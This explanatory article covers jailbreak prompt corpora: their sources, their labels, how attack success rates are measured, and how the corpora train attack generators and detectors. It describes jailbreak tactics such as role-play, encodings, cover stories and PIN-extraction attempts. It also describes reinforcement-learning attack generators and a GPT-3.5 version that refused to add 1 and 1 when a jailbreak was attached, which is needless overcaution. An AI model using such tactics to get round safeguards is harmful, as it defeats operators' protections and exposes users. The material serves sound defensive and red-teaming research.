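# Using collected jailbreak prompts to train attack generators and detectors

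## What is a jailbreak prompt, and what can a model learn from a collection of them?

Developers train chat assistants to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons, fraud or malware. A jailbreak prompt is an input written to make a model give help that its safety rules forbid. People have written and shared thousands of these prompts, and researchers gather them into jailbreak corpora, usually with labels and often with harmless prompts for contrast. Developers can use a corpus to train one model to write attacks and another to recognise them. The attack generator can help them find weaknesses before outsiders do, and the detector can stop an attack before it reaches the assistant.

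### Jailbreaks, harmful requests and prompt injections

A jailbreak starts from a request that the model would normally refuse. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines the jailbreak prompt as a transformation of that request, $P_j = T(P_{harm})$, where $P_{harm}$ is the plain harmful request and $T$ is some way of rewriting it. The model answers $P_j$, and a judge checks whether the answer fulfils $P_{harm}$. The judge does not use $P_j$, because its wording may no longer show what the attacker wanted.

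A jailbreak therefore starts from a plainly harmful request, which sometimes works without any rewriting. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to three small open models and took one answer to each. As judged by a language model, Llama 2-7B and Qwen3-8B complied with none of them and Vicuna-7B with 24%. Some requests that succeed against Vicuna with a jailbreak would therefore probably have succeeded without it.

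The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) groups hand-written jailbreak techniques by which of two weaknesses they exploit. Some, such as role-play, set the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. Others put the request into a form that the model understands but that its safety training did not cover, such as an encoding or a less common language.

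Prompt injection is different from jailbreaking, though Willison (2024), a software developer, complained on his weblog that he kept seeing people write "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in text that the model reads, which the model then follows instead of what the application or the user told it to do. For example, if an assistant summarises someone's email, a stranger can send that person a message containing an order addressed to the assistant. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, which are forbidden content and the model's own safety training, and an injection by its mechanism, which is untrusted text overriding trusted instructions. It also counts text that a user types directly as injection, as long as there are trusted instructions for it to override.

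Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap, but neither category contains the other. An instruction that makes a shop's support bot recommend a competitor is only an injection, because it doesn't bypass the model's safety training. If a model has no system prompt, a role-play prompt can still jailbreak it, but this isn't an injection because there are no earlier instructions to override.

### The PIN assistant and the four roles

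Suppose an operator puts a four-digit PIN in an assistant's standing instructions (its system prompt), with a rule never to reveal it. A user asks for the PIN outright, and the assistant refuses. He then claims to be an administrator who has lost his copy, asks for a short story in which a character reads the number aloud, and later asks for the digits in some disguised form. The first attempt is a plain forbidden request, and the other three are rewritings of it. A second user, who asks for a story about a safe-cracker and wants only the story, has sent a harmless look-alike, a prompt that resembles a jailbreak in form but asks for nothing forbidden.

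The PIN example is a borderline case of a jailbreak. Damianakis and Psounis class the extraction of a confidential system prompt as an injection that breaks only the application's rules, and NIST lists the exposure of private information as a separate goal from misuse. Here the PIN rule stands in for a safety rule. An attack on it has the same structure but harms nobody, and success is easier to check than with most harmful requests because the reply either reveals the digits or does not.

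Four roles recur in research on jailbreak attacks. NIST describes automated testing with an attacker model, a target model and a judge, and defenders can add a detector. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) classifies this kind of detection as a prompt-level defence, meaning one that leaves the protected model unchanged.

| Role | Receives | Returns | In the PIN example |
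|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | A prompt, on top of its standing instructions | A reply | The assistant refuses or gives up the digits |
| Attack generator | A goal, sometimes with examples or the results of earlier tries | A new jailbreak prompt | The goal "obtain the PIN" goes in, a fresh cover story comes out |
| Detector | A prompt | A verdict, attack or harmless, often as a score | The cover story goes in, "attack" comes out, and the assistant never sees the prompt |
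| Judge | The goal and the target's reply | A verdict, success or failure | A check for the digits in the reply |

The detector and the judge are easy to confuse because both give verdicts. The detector uses only the prompt and runs before the model replies. The judge usually works afterwards and uses the reply, although someone labelling a corpus also acts as a judge when deciding whether a prompt really asks for something harmful. A judge can be a person, a simple word search or another language model.

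The other models learn from the judge's verdicts, so they can learn its mistakes too. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. The attack had a success rate of 96.0% when a word search counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success, but only 2.7% when a language model judged whether each reply was specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. In the PIN example, the same mistake would be recording a leak when the assistant had only repeated the user's question.

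### Three kinds of training

A language model writes by assigning probabilities to the possible next words, or pieces of words, and choosing among them. Fine-tuning continues the training of a model that has already learnt the language, using a smaller, chosen set of examples. Each step adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the example answer becomes slightly more probable. A model fine-tuned on a few thousand cover stories will write more like them. A model fine-tuned on prompts paired with the answers "attack" and "harmless" becomes a detector. A target model fine-tuned on cover stories paired with refusals will refuse more of them. Yi and colleagues list this last use among the model-level defences.

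Reinforcement learning trains a model using scores, so nobody has to supply the right answer, as they do for fine-tuning on examples. The model writes attempts, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less so. For an attack generator, the reward can come from the judge, which gives 1 if the attack extracted the digits and 0 if it did not. NIST describes this arrangement and notes that no human has to refine the prompts during the process. Developers use the same method for defense in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward reflects which replies people prefer.

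A generator trained by reward can find attacks that no corpus contains. But if every attempt scores 0, the scores don't show which attempts were better. Training also reinforces whatever the judge rewards, even when the reward is undeserved. For example, a generator could get full reward under the word search described above for prompts that produce only a translated question.

Adversarial training is a way of choosing training examples, and it works with either method of learning. Trainers find inputs that make a model fail, pair them with the correct response, train the model on them, and repeat the search. The PIN assistant's developer would pair each cover story that worked with a refusal, retrain the assistant, and look for cover stories that still work. For a detector, the developer would add the attacks it missed to the training set with the correct label. The attacks can come from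 human testers, an old corpus, or an attack generator. If the generator is also trained, and each side is rewarded for beating the current version of the other, the procedure becomes self-play.

### What the percentages count

An attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed, or of attack goals that are achieved. Suppose an attacker sends one prompt to each of ten PIN assistants that hold different numbers. If three reveal their numbers, the rate is 30%.

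Evaluating a detector requires two rates. Suppose we test one on 40 attacks and 200 harmless prompts. If it flags 36 of the attacks, its true positive rate is 36/40, or 90%. If it also flags 4 of the harmless prompts, its false positive rate is 4/200, or 2%. Neither rate is very informative alone, since a detector that flags every prompt scores 100% on both.

Judges have these two rates as well, and their errors feed into the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the formula for the simple case of one try per goal. With a true success rate of $\alpha$, the measured rate will on average be

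$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR and FPR are the judge's true and false positive rates. Suppose a method really extracts the PIN 10% of the time, and the judge recognises 90% of the leaks but also reports a leak in 20% of the failures. The measured rate is then 9% plus 18%, or 27%, and two thirds of the recorded successes never happened.

The number of tries can distort a comparison even more. Suppose the attacker sends ten prompts to each of the ten assistants, and six assistants leak once each while the other four never do. The success rate per try is 6 in 100, or 6%. If one success in ten tries is enough to count an assistant as beaten, the rate is 6 in 10, or 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published attack success rates, despite the name, reflect the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. Papers also differ in how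 many tries they allow per goal.

If every try has the same chance $p$ of success, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a 1% chance on a single try grows to about 60% over 90 tries. They add that the formula may not hold for attackers who adapt or requests of unequal difficulty. Unequal difficulty can change the result a lot. If the success rate averages 10% per try, ten tries will on average beat about 65% of assistants when each leaks with a 10% chance, but only 10% when one assistant in ten always leaks and the others never do. Converting between a per-try success rate and a success rate over $K$ tries therefore requires a record for each goal.

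Researchers have published comparisons that gave one jailbreak method many more attempts than another. In 2023 Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own method against Llama 2-13B and 31% for a rival. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the first figure was based on the most promising of 392 replies per request, and the second on a single reply. They then sent Llama 2-7B plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, 50 times each at a higher randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best jailbreak in an earlier large comparison had reached 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

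Nguyen and colleagues saw the same effect at an ordinary level of randomness. Llama 2-7B complied with none of their 50 plain requests when asked each one once, but when asked each one 100 times, it complied at least once with half of them. When they read the replies informally, they estimated the second figure at closer to 42%. Llama 2-7B is a small model from 2023, so these percentages do not carry over to current assistants, though compliance still depends on the number of tries.

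The right count depends on the question. An attacker who can retry freely needs only one success, so the operator of the PIN assistant should care about the rate over many tries. Someone comparing two attack generators should allow both the same number of tries and score them with the same judge.

### Two uses for one corpus

A jailbreak corpus can be used to train an attack generator or a detector. A model fine-tuned on the attacks learns roughly which texts are probable given that they are attacks, and can then write new ones. A model trained on both attacks and ordinary prompts learns how probable it is that a given text is an attack.

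Both models are limited by their training data. A generator trained to imitate collected attacks learns how they look, whether or not they worked, and many did not. Damianakis and Psounis collected submissions to two public prompt-injection contests, and only about 2% of the distinct entries achieved their objective. A detector learns whatever features distinguish the attacks from the harmless prompts in its training data. If every story in that data is an attack, the detector blocks a user who asks for a story about a safe-cracker.

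Training the generator and detector in turn could let each make up for what the other lacks. The generator can supply attacks that the corpus never contained, and the detector's misses show which of those attacks to train on more. This setup resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to imitate real data by training against a second network that tries to distinguish its output from real data. It is an open question whether this training would teach the generator to write attacks that work on real assistants and the detector to stop attacks that real people send, or only make each better at beating the other.

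## Where do collections of jailbreak prompts come from, and what do their labels mean?

Researchers have gathered jailbreak prompts from internet forums, from games and competitions, and from logs of ordinary conversations with chatbots. Some have also used language models to combine old tactics into new prompts. The definition of a jailbreak varies between collections, and a generator or detector learns whichever definition was used to label its training data.

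### Forums and chat servers

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early corpus that later researchers have often reused. The team collected 15,140 prompts that people posted between December 2022 and December 2023, and counted 1,405 as jailbreaks. The prompts came from 14 sources: Reddit forums, Discord servers, prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. The paper is named after an early template that tells the chatbot to play a character with no rules.

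Most of the labels came from the people who posted the prompts. Shen and colleagues looked for posts that users had tagged as jailbreaks, and treated everything on a forum devoted to jailbreaking as a candidate. On one website, they counted a prompt as a jailbreak if its title or description contained the word "jailbreak". To check the labels, three people independently labelled 200 of the jailbreaks and 200 of the other prompts. They agreed almost perfectly with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925 (1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

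Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, nonetheless called these labels inaccurate and relabelled the jailbreaks by hand before reusing them. Both groups could be right, because the kappa measures agreement among the three labellers, not between them and the users' tags. Piet and colleagues also defined jailbreaks more narrowly, as general-purpose prompts that can carry any harmful request. They objected to the harmless prompts too, because prompts shared on forums are unlike what people normally type into a chatbot.

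Their own corpus has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated from February to December 2023. They took the harmless requests from WildChat, a log of real conversations. Besides the relabelled prompts, they used archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which jailbreaks worked. For each day, they sampled jailbreaks in proportion to each one's net votes, so the corpus roughly imitates how popular prompts spread.

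### Games and competitions

In a game, every player has a known target and a goal that is easy to check. In Lakera's Gandalf, players try to make a model leak a secret from its standing instructions, as in the PIN example. In Tensor Trust, players write defences for their own accounts and attacks on other players' accounts. In HackAPrompt, a 2023 competition, people tried to make a model abandon its task and print a different phrase. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a later contest in which players hid instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Many of the attacks from these contests are prompt injections, and only some are also jailbreaks.

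*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger competition of this kind, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. In most scenarios, a program checked the agent's actions and a language model scored the reply.

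The competition yielded 8,648 successful attacks, or about 3% of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants chose which attempts to submit for judging, and those they didn't submit counted as failures. They could also see the conversation and the exact action they had to cause. Real attackers often can't, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

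### WildTeaming and harmless look-alikes

In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) collected tactics instead of whole prompts. Their method, WildTeaming, mines tactics from real conversations and then combines them.

For the mining step, the researchers took conversations from WildChat and a similar log, LMSYS-Chat-1M, that an automatic filter had flagged as harmful. They sent the users' prompts to a lightly safety-trained model and kept the roughly 16,850 that drew a harmful reply. They read about 200 of these and identified 35 tactics, such as role-play or a misleading ethical justification. GPT-4 then separated the underlying request from the tactics in every prompt, proposing a new tactic when the list didn't cover one. It found about 105,000 uses of tactics, which the researchers grouped by meaning into 5,688 distinct tactics.

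In the combining step, a language model rewrites a plain harmful request using a random selection of tactics. One filter discards rewrites that have drifted from the original request, and another discards those that are no longer harmful. The attack generator needs no training of its own because the variety comes from the tactics.

Jiang and colleagues used this method to build WildJailbreak, a corpus of about 262,000 prompts with model-written replies. It has four parts:

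| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 50,050 | 50,050 |
| Jailbreak wording | 82,728 | 78,706 |

Training on the harmless prompts worded like jailbreaks teaches a model not to refuse a prompt for its form alone. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreaks were close in meaning to ordinary requests for games and role-play.

Jiang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on different parts of the corpus, along with general instructions. When they used all four parts, the model complied with 1.7% of new WildTeaming attacks and refused 1.6% of new look-alikes. When they used only the harmful prompts, it complied with 0.2% of the attacks but refused 54.4% of the look-alikes.

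Training on the harmless prompts also seemed to help against attacks from outside the dataset. On human-written templates from Shen and colleagues' collection, attacks succeeded 14.0% of the time against the model trained on all four parts and 36.7% of the time against the one trained only on harmful prompts. This comparison is informative because the other test prompts came from the same process as the training data. The look-alike test was also small, with 250 prompts.

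### Newer and larger collections

The biggest recent corpus is JailbreakDB, which Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) presented in *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*. It combines 48 older sources of jailbreaks and 14 of harmless prompts, and contains 445,752 jailbreak prompts, each paired with a system prompt, and 1,094,122 harmless ones. Hong, Wu and colleagues also released 166,200 records of how models replied to harmful requests under different attacks and defences, with the settings and the judges' verdicts.

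Other large collections come from applying a few techniques to many requests. *DecipherGuard* (2025) uses 18,790 jailbreak prompts, made by applying 10 known techniques to 1,879 harmful requests. This is enough to compare the techniques, but the collection contains only 10 kinds of attack.

### Three meanings of a label

The label "jailbreak" can mean that a prompt looks like an attack, that its underlying request is harmful, or that it worked against a particular model on a particular date. A single prompt can meet some of these definitions and not others. Suppose a user asks the PIN assistant for a short story in which a character reads the number aloud. The wording looks harmless because it claims no special authority and doesn't tell the assistant to ignore its rules, but the request is harmful because the user wants the real PIN. If the assistant prints the real PIN in March but writes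 the story with an invented number after an update in June, the attack succeeds in March and fails in June. A judge that counts any four digits as a leak would record a success both times.

The main corpora use different meanings:

| Collection | Size | What the label records |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 1,405 jailbreaks, 13,735 other prompts | Users presented the prompt as a jailbreak |
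| WildJailbreak, by Jiang and colleagues | 262,000 prompts, in four parts | Whether the request is harmful, and whether a model reworded it |
| Piet and colleagues | 3,900 jailbreaks, 19,650 harmless requests | The prompt contains a general-purpose jailbreak |
| JailbreakDB, by Hong and colleagues | 445,752 jailbreaks, 1,094,122 harmless prompts | The prompt attempts to get round a model's safeguards |
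| Dziemian and colleagues | 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts | The attack worked on a named model |

Whether a request counts as harmful depends on whose rules apply. Shen and colleagues took their forbidden topics from OpenAI's usage policy, which at the time covered legal and financial advice as well as malware. Without a jailbreak, GPT-3.5 answered 96.7% of their questions on political lobbying. With jailbreaks, the average fell to 89.6%, partly because some prompts worded as jailbreaks made the model less likely to comply by setting up a character who declined to discuss the subject.

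The source of a prompt is also an unreliable label. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) uses 2.2 million conversations, some from hacking events and from a site where people shared their wildest chats. The researchers read a sample from these sources and found that most of the conversations were not jailbreak attempts. They therefore counted a jailbreak as successful only if the user's message and the reply both scored above 0.5 for toxicity. This rule would miss a jailbreak that leaked a PIN, because four digits are not toxic, and it might count an exchange of insults as a success.

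Success labels also depend on the judge. When Hong and colleagues judged the same replies again, the measured success rate changed with the description of the forbidden behaviour they gave the judge. They also found that a low success rate can mean the model could not carry out the reworded request, rather than that it refused. An encoded request might fail against a weak model for this reason and succeed against a stronger one that can decode it.

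Mixing these meanings can make a detector look worse than it is. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested a detector that its developers had fine-tuned to recognise prompt injections. The detector flagged 0% of the plain harmful requests in his data. An operator who wants to block those requests needs another tool, but the result doesn't show that the detector failed at its intended task.

### Copies, old prompts and one-off successes

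People who find a jailbreak that works usually change it a little and share it again. Shen and colleagues linked prompts with similar text and found 131 groups of variants. On average, the 11 groups with nine or more prompts appeared on seven sources over 208 days, while the smaller groups appeared on two sources over 42 days.

Removing exact copies can leave near-copies behind. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies but still found 63 successful attacks that differed only slightly from each other. All 63 came from one participant, and together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. A generator trained to imitate the successful attacks would train on 63 versions of this template, and a detector could catch all 63 by learning that one template.

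Researchers also copy prompts from one corpus to another. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) reuses all 1,405 of Shen and colleagues' jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues' corpus includes the prompts on JailbreakChat, and Piet and colleagues later drew on both. Someone who trains a detector on one corpus and tests it on another may therefore be testing it on prompts it was trained on.

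Jailbreaks can also stop working. Shen and colleagues tried 55 prompts from their largest groups on three versions of GPT-3.5 and measured the share of replies that answered a forbidden question. The average was 68.5% for the March 2023 version, 67.1% for June and 10.3% for November. Without jailbreaks, each version answered about 41% of the questions, so the model had not become stricter in general. The November version refused to add 1 and 1 when the question came with a jailbreak that no longer worked. This suggests that OpenAI had found a way to recognise the prompts themselves. When Shen and colleagues reworded the prompts, the average rose to between 27% and 39%, so the tactics still partly worked with different wording.

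A label that records an attack's success against only one model is weak evidence of how other models would respond. Jiang and colleagues tried the same 2,000 WildTeaming attacks on 25 models, and the share that succeeded ranged from 14.8% for the smaller Llama 3 to 76.2% for Mistral-7B. Newer versions of a model aren't always safer. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 complied with 43.9% of the attacks, and the January 2024 version complied with 61.2%.

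The same is true of much newer models. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks from their competition and tried each one on every model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, while the 44 attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Many attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model they had originally worked on. A more useful label would give the success rate over several tries, the model version, the date and the judge.

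### Why random splits flatter a detector

Developers usually test a detector on prompts that they kept out of its training data, and often choose these at random. If the corpus contains near-copies, a random split can put variants of the same template in both sets, which lets the detector score well by memorizing templates. Suppose each prompt has an 80% chance of going into the training set. If a test prompt has one near-copy in the corpus, there is an 80% chance that the copy is in the training set. If it has nine, the chance that none of them is in the training set is $0.2^9$, or about one in two million.

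Fomin measured how much random splits can mislead. He combined 18 datasets, with about 105,000 prompts, and trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of a language model as it read each prompt. He scored them by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. With random splits, a classifier based on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996. When he tested on each dataset in turn after training on the others, the AUC was 0.912, so the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. For three other language models, the AUC fell by 8 to 16.5 points.

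The drop in accuracy varied a lot between datasets. Mosscap is a set of attacks from a password game with the same standing instructions as Gandalf. The classifier labeled 99.5% of Mosscap test prompts correctly after training on other Mosscap prompts, but 79.4% without any in its training data. For the Safeguard dataset, the figures were 97.9% and 96.7%. Fomin used somewhat different samples for the two measurements, so the gaps are approximate.

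Near-copies are probably only part of the explanation. Of the 17 datasets in Fomin's main comparison, six contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts, so for those 11, recognising the dataset was enough to predict the label. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. But when Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to act as shortcuts, the result barely changed, and he doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Some of the gap may also come from the labels, since leaving out a dataset can remove the only examples of what its creators meant by an attack.

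A fairer way to split a corpus is to keep each family of attacks, or each source, entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. This tests whether the detector recognises out-of-distribution attacks. Copies have to be removed first, because leaving out a dataset achieves little if its prompts are also in another one. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation that does both and also fixes the false positive rate in advance.

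The other way is to train on older prompts and test on newer ones, which matches how detectors are used. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of their data, and the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. A random split would have hidden much of this change by mixing later jailbreaks into the training data.

These splits can also be too pessimistic. Many real users paste in old templates, which a detector that has memorised them will catch, and a test that leaves out every familiar template doesn't measure this benefit. But neither split includes an attacker who studies the detector and adapts to it, so a real attacker could succeed more often than in either test.

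### Should researchers publish corpora and generators?

The main argument for publishing is that people outside the large AI companies also need data for defences. Jiang and colleagues point out that leading developers keep their safety-training data private, even when they release the models. Jiang's team published WildJailbreak along with their code and models. In their experiments, a model fine-tuned with older public safety data complied with 66.0% of plain harmful requests in a standard test, while one fine-tuned with WildJailbreak complied with 3.1%.

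A second argument is that many of the prompts are already public, which is the reason Piet and colleagues give for releasing theirs. Shen and colleagues also released their corpus. They first reported their findings to four model developers and a prompt-sharing website, but only one had acknowledged the report by the time they submitted the paper. The organisers of *LLMail-Inject* published all of their contest's attacks, with annotations and details of the defences.

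These arguments are weaker for new attacks that still work. Dziemian and colleagues published their test environment but only 95 attacks, all of which had worked against Qwen but failed against every closed model. They gave each participating company the attacks on its own models, and gave the full data to two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They also offer to run the full set of tests on request, so outsiders can evaluate a model without receiving the attacks.

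A trained attack generator is riskier to publish than a list of prompts, because developers can block the prompts on a list but a generator can write new ones. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI would not release GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack its other models. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test*, OpenAI has kept the model inside the company to keep its skills away from real attackers.

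Jiang and colleagues' decision to publish WildTeaming is easier to defend because WildTeaming relies on tactics from public logs and on language models that anyone could already use. Publishing a detector carries some risk too, since an attacker with a copy can privately test prompts until one gets through. Fomin released the code for training and testing his classifiers, but not the trained classifiers.

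Withholding attacks also hurts defenders. An outside researcher who trains a detector on Dziemian and colleagues' 95 public attacks has no examples of the ones that beat the strongest models. A detector most needs to catch those attacks, because they also worked best on the other models.

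## How does a collection become a model that writes new attacks?

Researchers trained models to write attacks before large collections of jailbreaks existed. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one language model to find questions that made another reply offensively. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before someone else does.

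The target model was a chatbot that ran on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. The researchers had no attacks to start from, so they had Gopher write half a million questions that one might ask a person. A smaller classifier judged 3.7% of the chatbot's replies offensive, which gave the researchers a collection of 18,444 successful questions. They then compared several ways of using the collection to get more.

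These questions weren't jailbreaks, because any offensive reply counted as a success, whereas a jailbreak has to get a particular forbidden request answered. But the same training methods work on a jailbreak corpus.

### Four ways to use a collection

The simplest method is to put examples in the prompt. After reading several attacks in a row, a language model tends to continue with another. If $p_0$ is the untrained model and $e_1,\dots,e_k$ are the examples, each new attack is a sample

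$$x \sim p_0(x \mid e_1,\dots,e_k).$$

A language model can write new attacks without further training by continuing a list of examples, and this method favours text that could plausibly come next in the list. Perez and colleagues chose the examples at random from a first batch of questions, but made those that had drawn offensive replies more likely to be chosen. The new questions drew offensive replies more often than the first batch and were about as varied.

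Likelihood training instead fine-tunes the model's internal numbers, $\theta$, on the attacks in a corpus $D$:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{x\in D} \log p_\theta(x).$$

The sum is highest when the model writes each kind of attack as often as it appears in the corpus, whether or not the attacks worked.

To take success into account, trainers can run the attacks against a target model, keep those that work, and train on them alone:

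$$\max_\theta \sum_{x\in D} s(x)\,\log p_\theta(x),$$

where $s(x)$ is 1 if the judge recorded a success and 0 otherwise. This rewards resemblance to past successes. Perez and colleagues fine-tuned Gopher in this way on most of its successful questions. The new questions succeeded about as often as those from the prompting method but were less varied.

Reinforcement learning drops the fixed corpus. If $r(x)$ is the judge's reward for an attempt $x$, training maximises

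$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_0).$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model $p_0$, where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures the drift and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, the model can get the highest average reward by repeating its single best attack.

Perez and colleagues tried three penalty strengths, starting from the fine-tuned model. With the weakest, over 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible". The model had converged on asking what someone would do if they were invisible. With the strongest, the questions were about as varied and as successful as those paid human testers had written for an earlier dataset.

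### Why success rises while variety falls

Selecting for success removes variety. For example, suppose 90% of a corpus belongs to family X, whose attacks succeed 2% of the time, and 10% belongs to family Y, whose attacks succeed 40% of the time. A generator that imitates the corpus perfectly succeeds $0.9\times 2\% + 0.1\times 40\%$, or 5.8%, of the time.

Now suppose we keep only the successes and retrain. X supplies 1.8 of every 5.8 successes and Y supplies the other 4, so the new mix is 31% X and 69% Y, and the success rate rises to 28%. After a second round, the mix is 2% X and 98% Y, and the success rate is 39%. Each round multiplies a family's share by its success rate, so the ratio of Y to X grows twentyfold each time, from 1:9 to 20:9 to 400:9.

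The last column of the table shows what happens if the target's developer then blocks family Y completely:

| Generator | Share of X | Share of Y | Success rate | Success rate with Y blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates the corpus | 90% | 10% | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| Retrained once | 31% | 69% | 28% | 0.6% |
| Retrained twice | 2% | 98% | 39% | 0.04% |

The generator retrained twice had the highest success rate, but it is now the worst at finding the remaining weakness. About one in 2,300 of its attempts still works, compared with one in 56 of the imitator's.

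The penalty in reinforcement learning limits this drift. The best possible solution to the penalised objective is

$$p^*(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

which means that each attack keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. If we treat each family's success rate as its reward, $\beta = 0.2$ gives a mix of 57% X and 43% Y with a success rate of 18%. Halving $\beta$ gives 17% and 83%, with a success rate of 34%. The penalty therefore lets the trainer choose how much variety to give up for success.

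Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured it in a setting much closer to jailbreaking. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned to attack Phi-4-mini, a smaller Microsoft model, which in turn learned to refuse the attacks that worked. The attacker's reward depended only on success, as judged by a classifier.

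To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight prompts for each of 26 harmful requests, then calculated how much the eight differed in meaning. After 24 updates, three separate runs kept 63%, 61% and 63% of the original variety. The first prompt worked on the original Phi-4-mini for at most 4% of requests before the updates and for between 58% and 85% after them.

The mix of tactics also changed during training. Prompts that present the request as fiction or a hypothetical made up none of the untrained attacker's 20 successes, but 63% of the 5,616 successes in the last three batches of training attacks. At the final update, their share ranged from 32% to 79% across runs.

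Some of the drop in spread is due to longer prompts, which tend to score as more alike. When Tava compared prompts of similar length, the runs kept 68% to 72% of the original spread. Tava also decided to stop the experiment after seeing interim results, so the reported error margins are probably too narrow.

The attacker's spread could have narrowed because the target was changing, since a target that learns to refuse some attacks leaves fewer that work. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tested this by leaving the target unchanged in one run. The spread still fell to 52% of its original value after 24 updates, compared with 55% when the target was also learning. It fell sooner against the unchanged target, but Tava made only one run of each kind, so this difference could be chance.

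The records suggest that the reward was the cause instead. In all 72 updates of the three earlier runs, the successful attacks were more similar to each other than the attacks as a whole were, so each update trained the attacker towards a narrower set. This fits the X/Y example, though Tava didn't test this explanation by changing the reward.

A small advantage in success rate may be enough for one family of attacks to dominate. In the later iterations of the run with a learning target, attacks with the most common four-word opening succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for other attacks. By the end, 83% to 88% of attacks used that opening. Under the retraining rule in the X/Y example, success rates of 62% and 52% would multiply the ratio between two families by 1.19 each round, or about 68-fold over 24 rounds.

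### Using generated attacks for defence

A developer can pair generated attacks with refusals and fine-tune a target model on them. *Attack Prompt Generation for Red Teaming and Defending Large Language Models* (2023) describes an early attempt that started from a small set of human-written prompts. GPT-3.5 wrote imitations of them, the target replied, and GPT-3.5 scored each reply for harm on a scale from 0 to 10. Prompts that drew harmful replies joined the examples for the next round. The generator's weights never changed, but the process selected examples for success, as in the X/Y example.

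The researchers used these prompts to train two versions of Alpaca, a model without specific safety training. After each round of fine-tuning, they checked which of the original attacks still worked, generated more like those, and trained again. For the version with 7 billion parameters, the average harm score changed as follows, depending on the size of the training set:

| Test prompts | Before | After |
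|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the same generator | 8.49 | 0.01 to 0.06 |
| 51 hand-written attacks | 6.63 | 1.96 to 2.14 |
| 200 prompts from an older generated dataset | 4.12 | 0.93 to 1.69 |

The defence almost eliminated harmful replies to the generator's own kind of prompt but was clearly weaker on the other two sets. More training data did not always help. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the harm score on hand-written attacks was 4.57 after training on the largest set and 1.06 after training on the middle-sized one. The researchers noticed that some models had begun writing stray text after a refusal, which raised the judge's score, so part of the remaining harm may be measurement error.

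They also tested the model on five reading and reasoning tests and found little overall change. These tests contain no harmless prompts that resemble attacks, so they can't measure whether the model had started to refuse those too. *Fortifying Ethical Boundaries in AI* (2024) later combined the five released sets of generated prompts into a test of 2,120 prompts.

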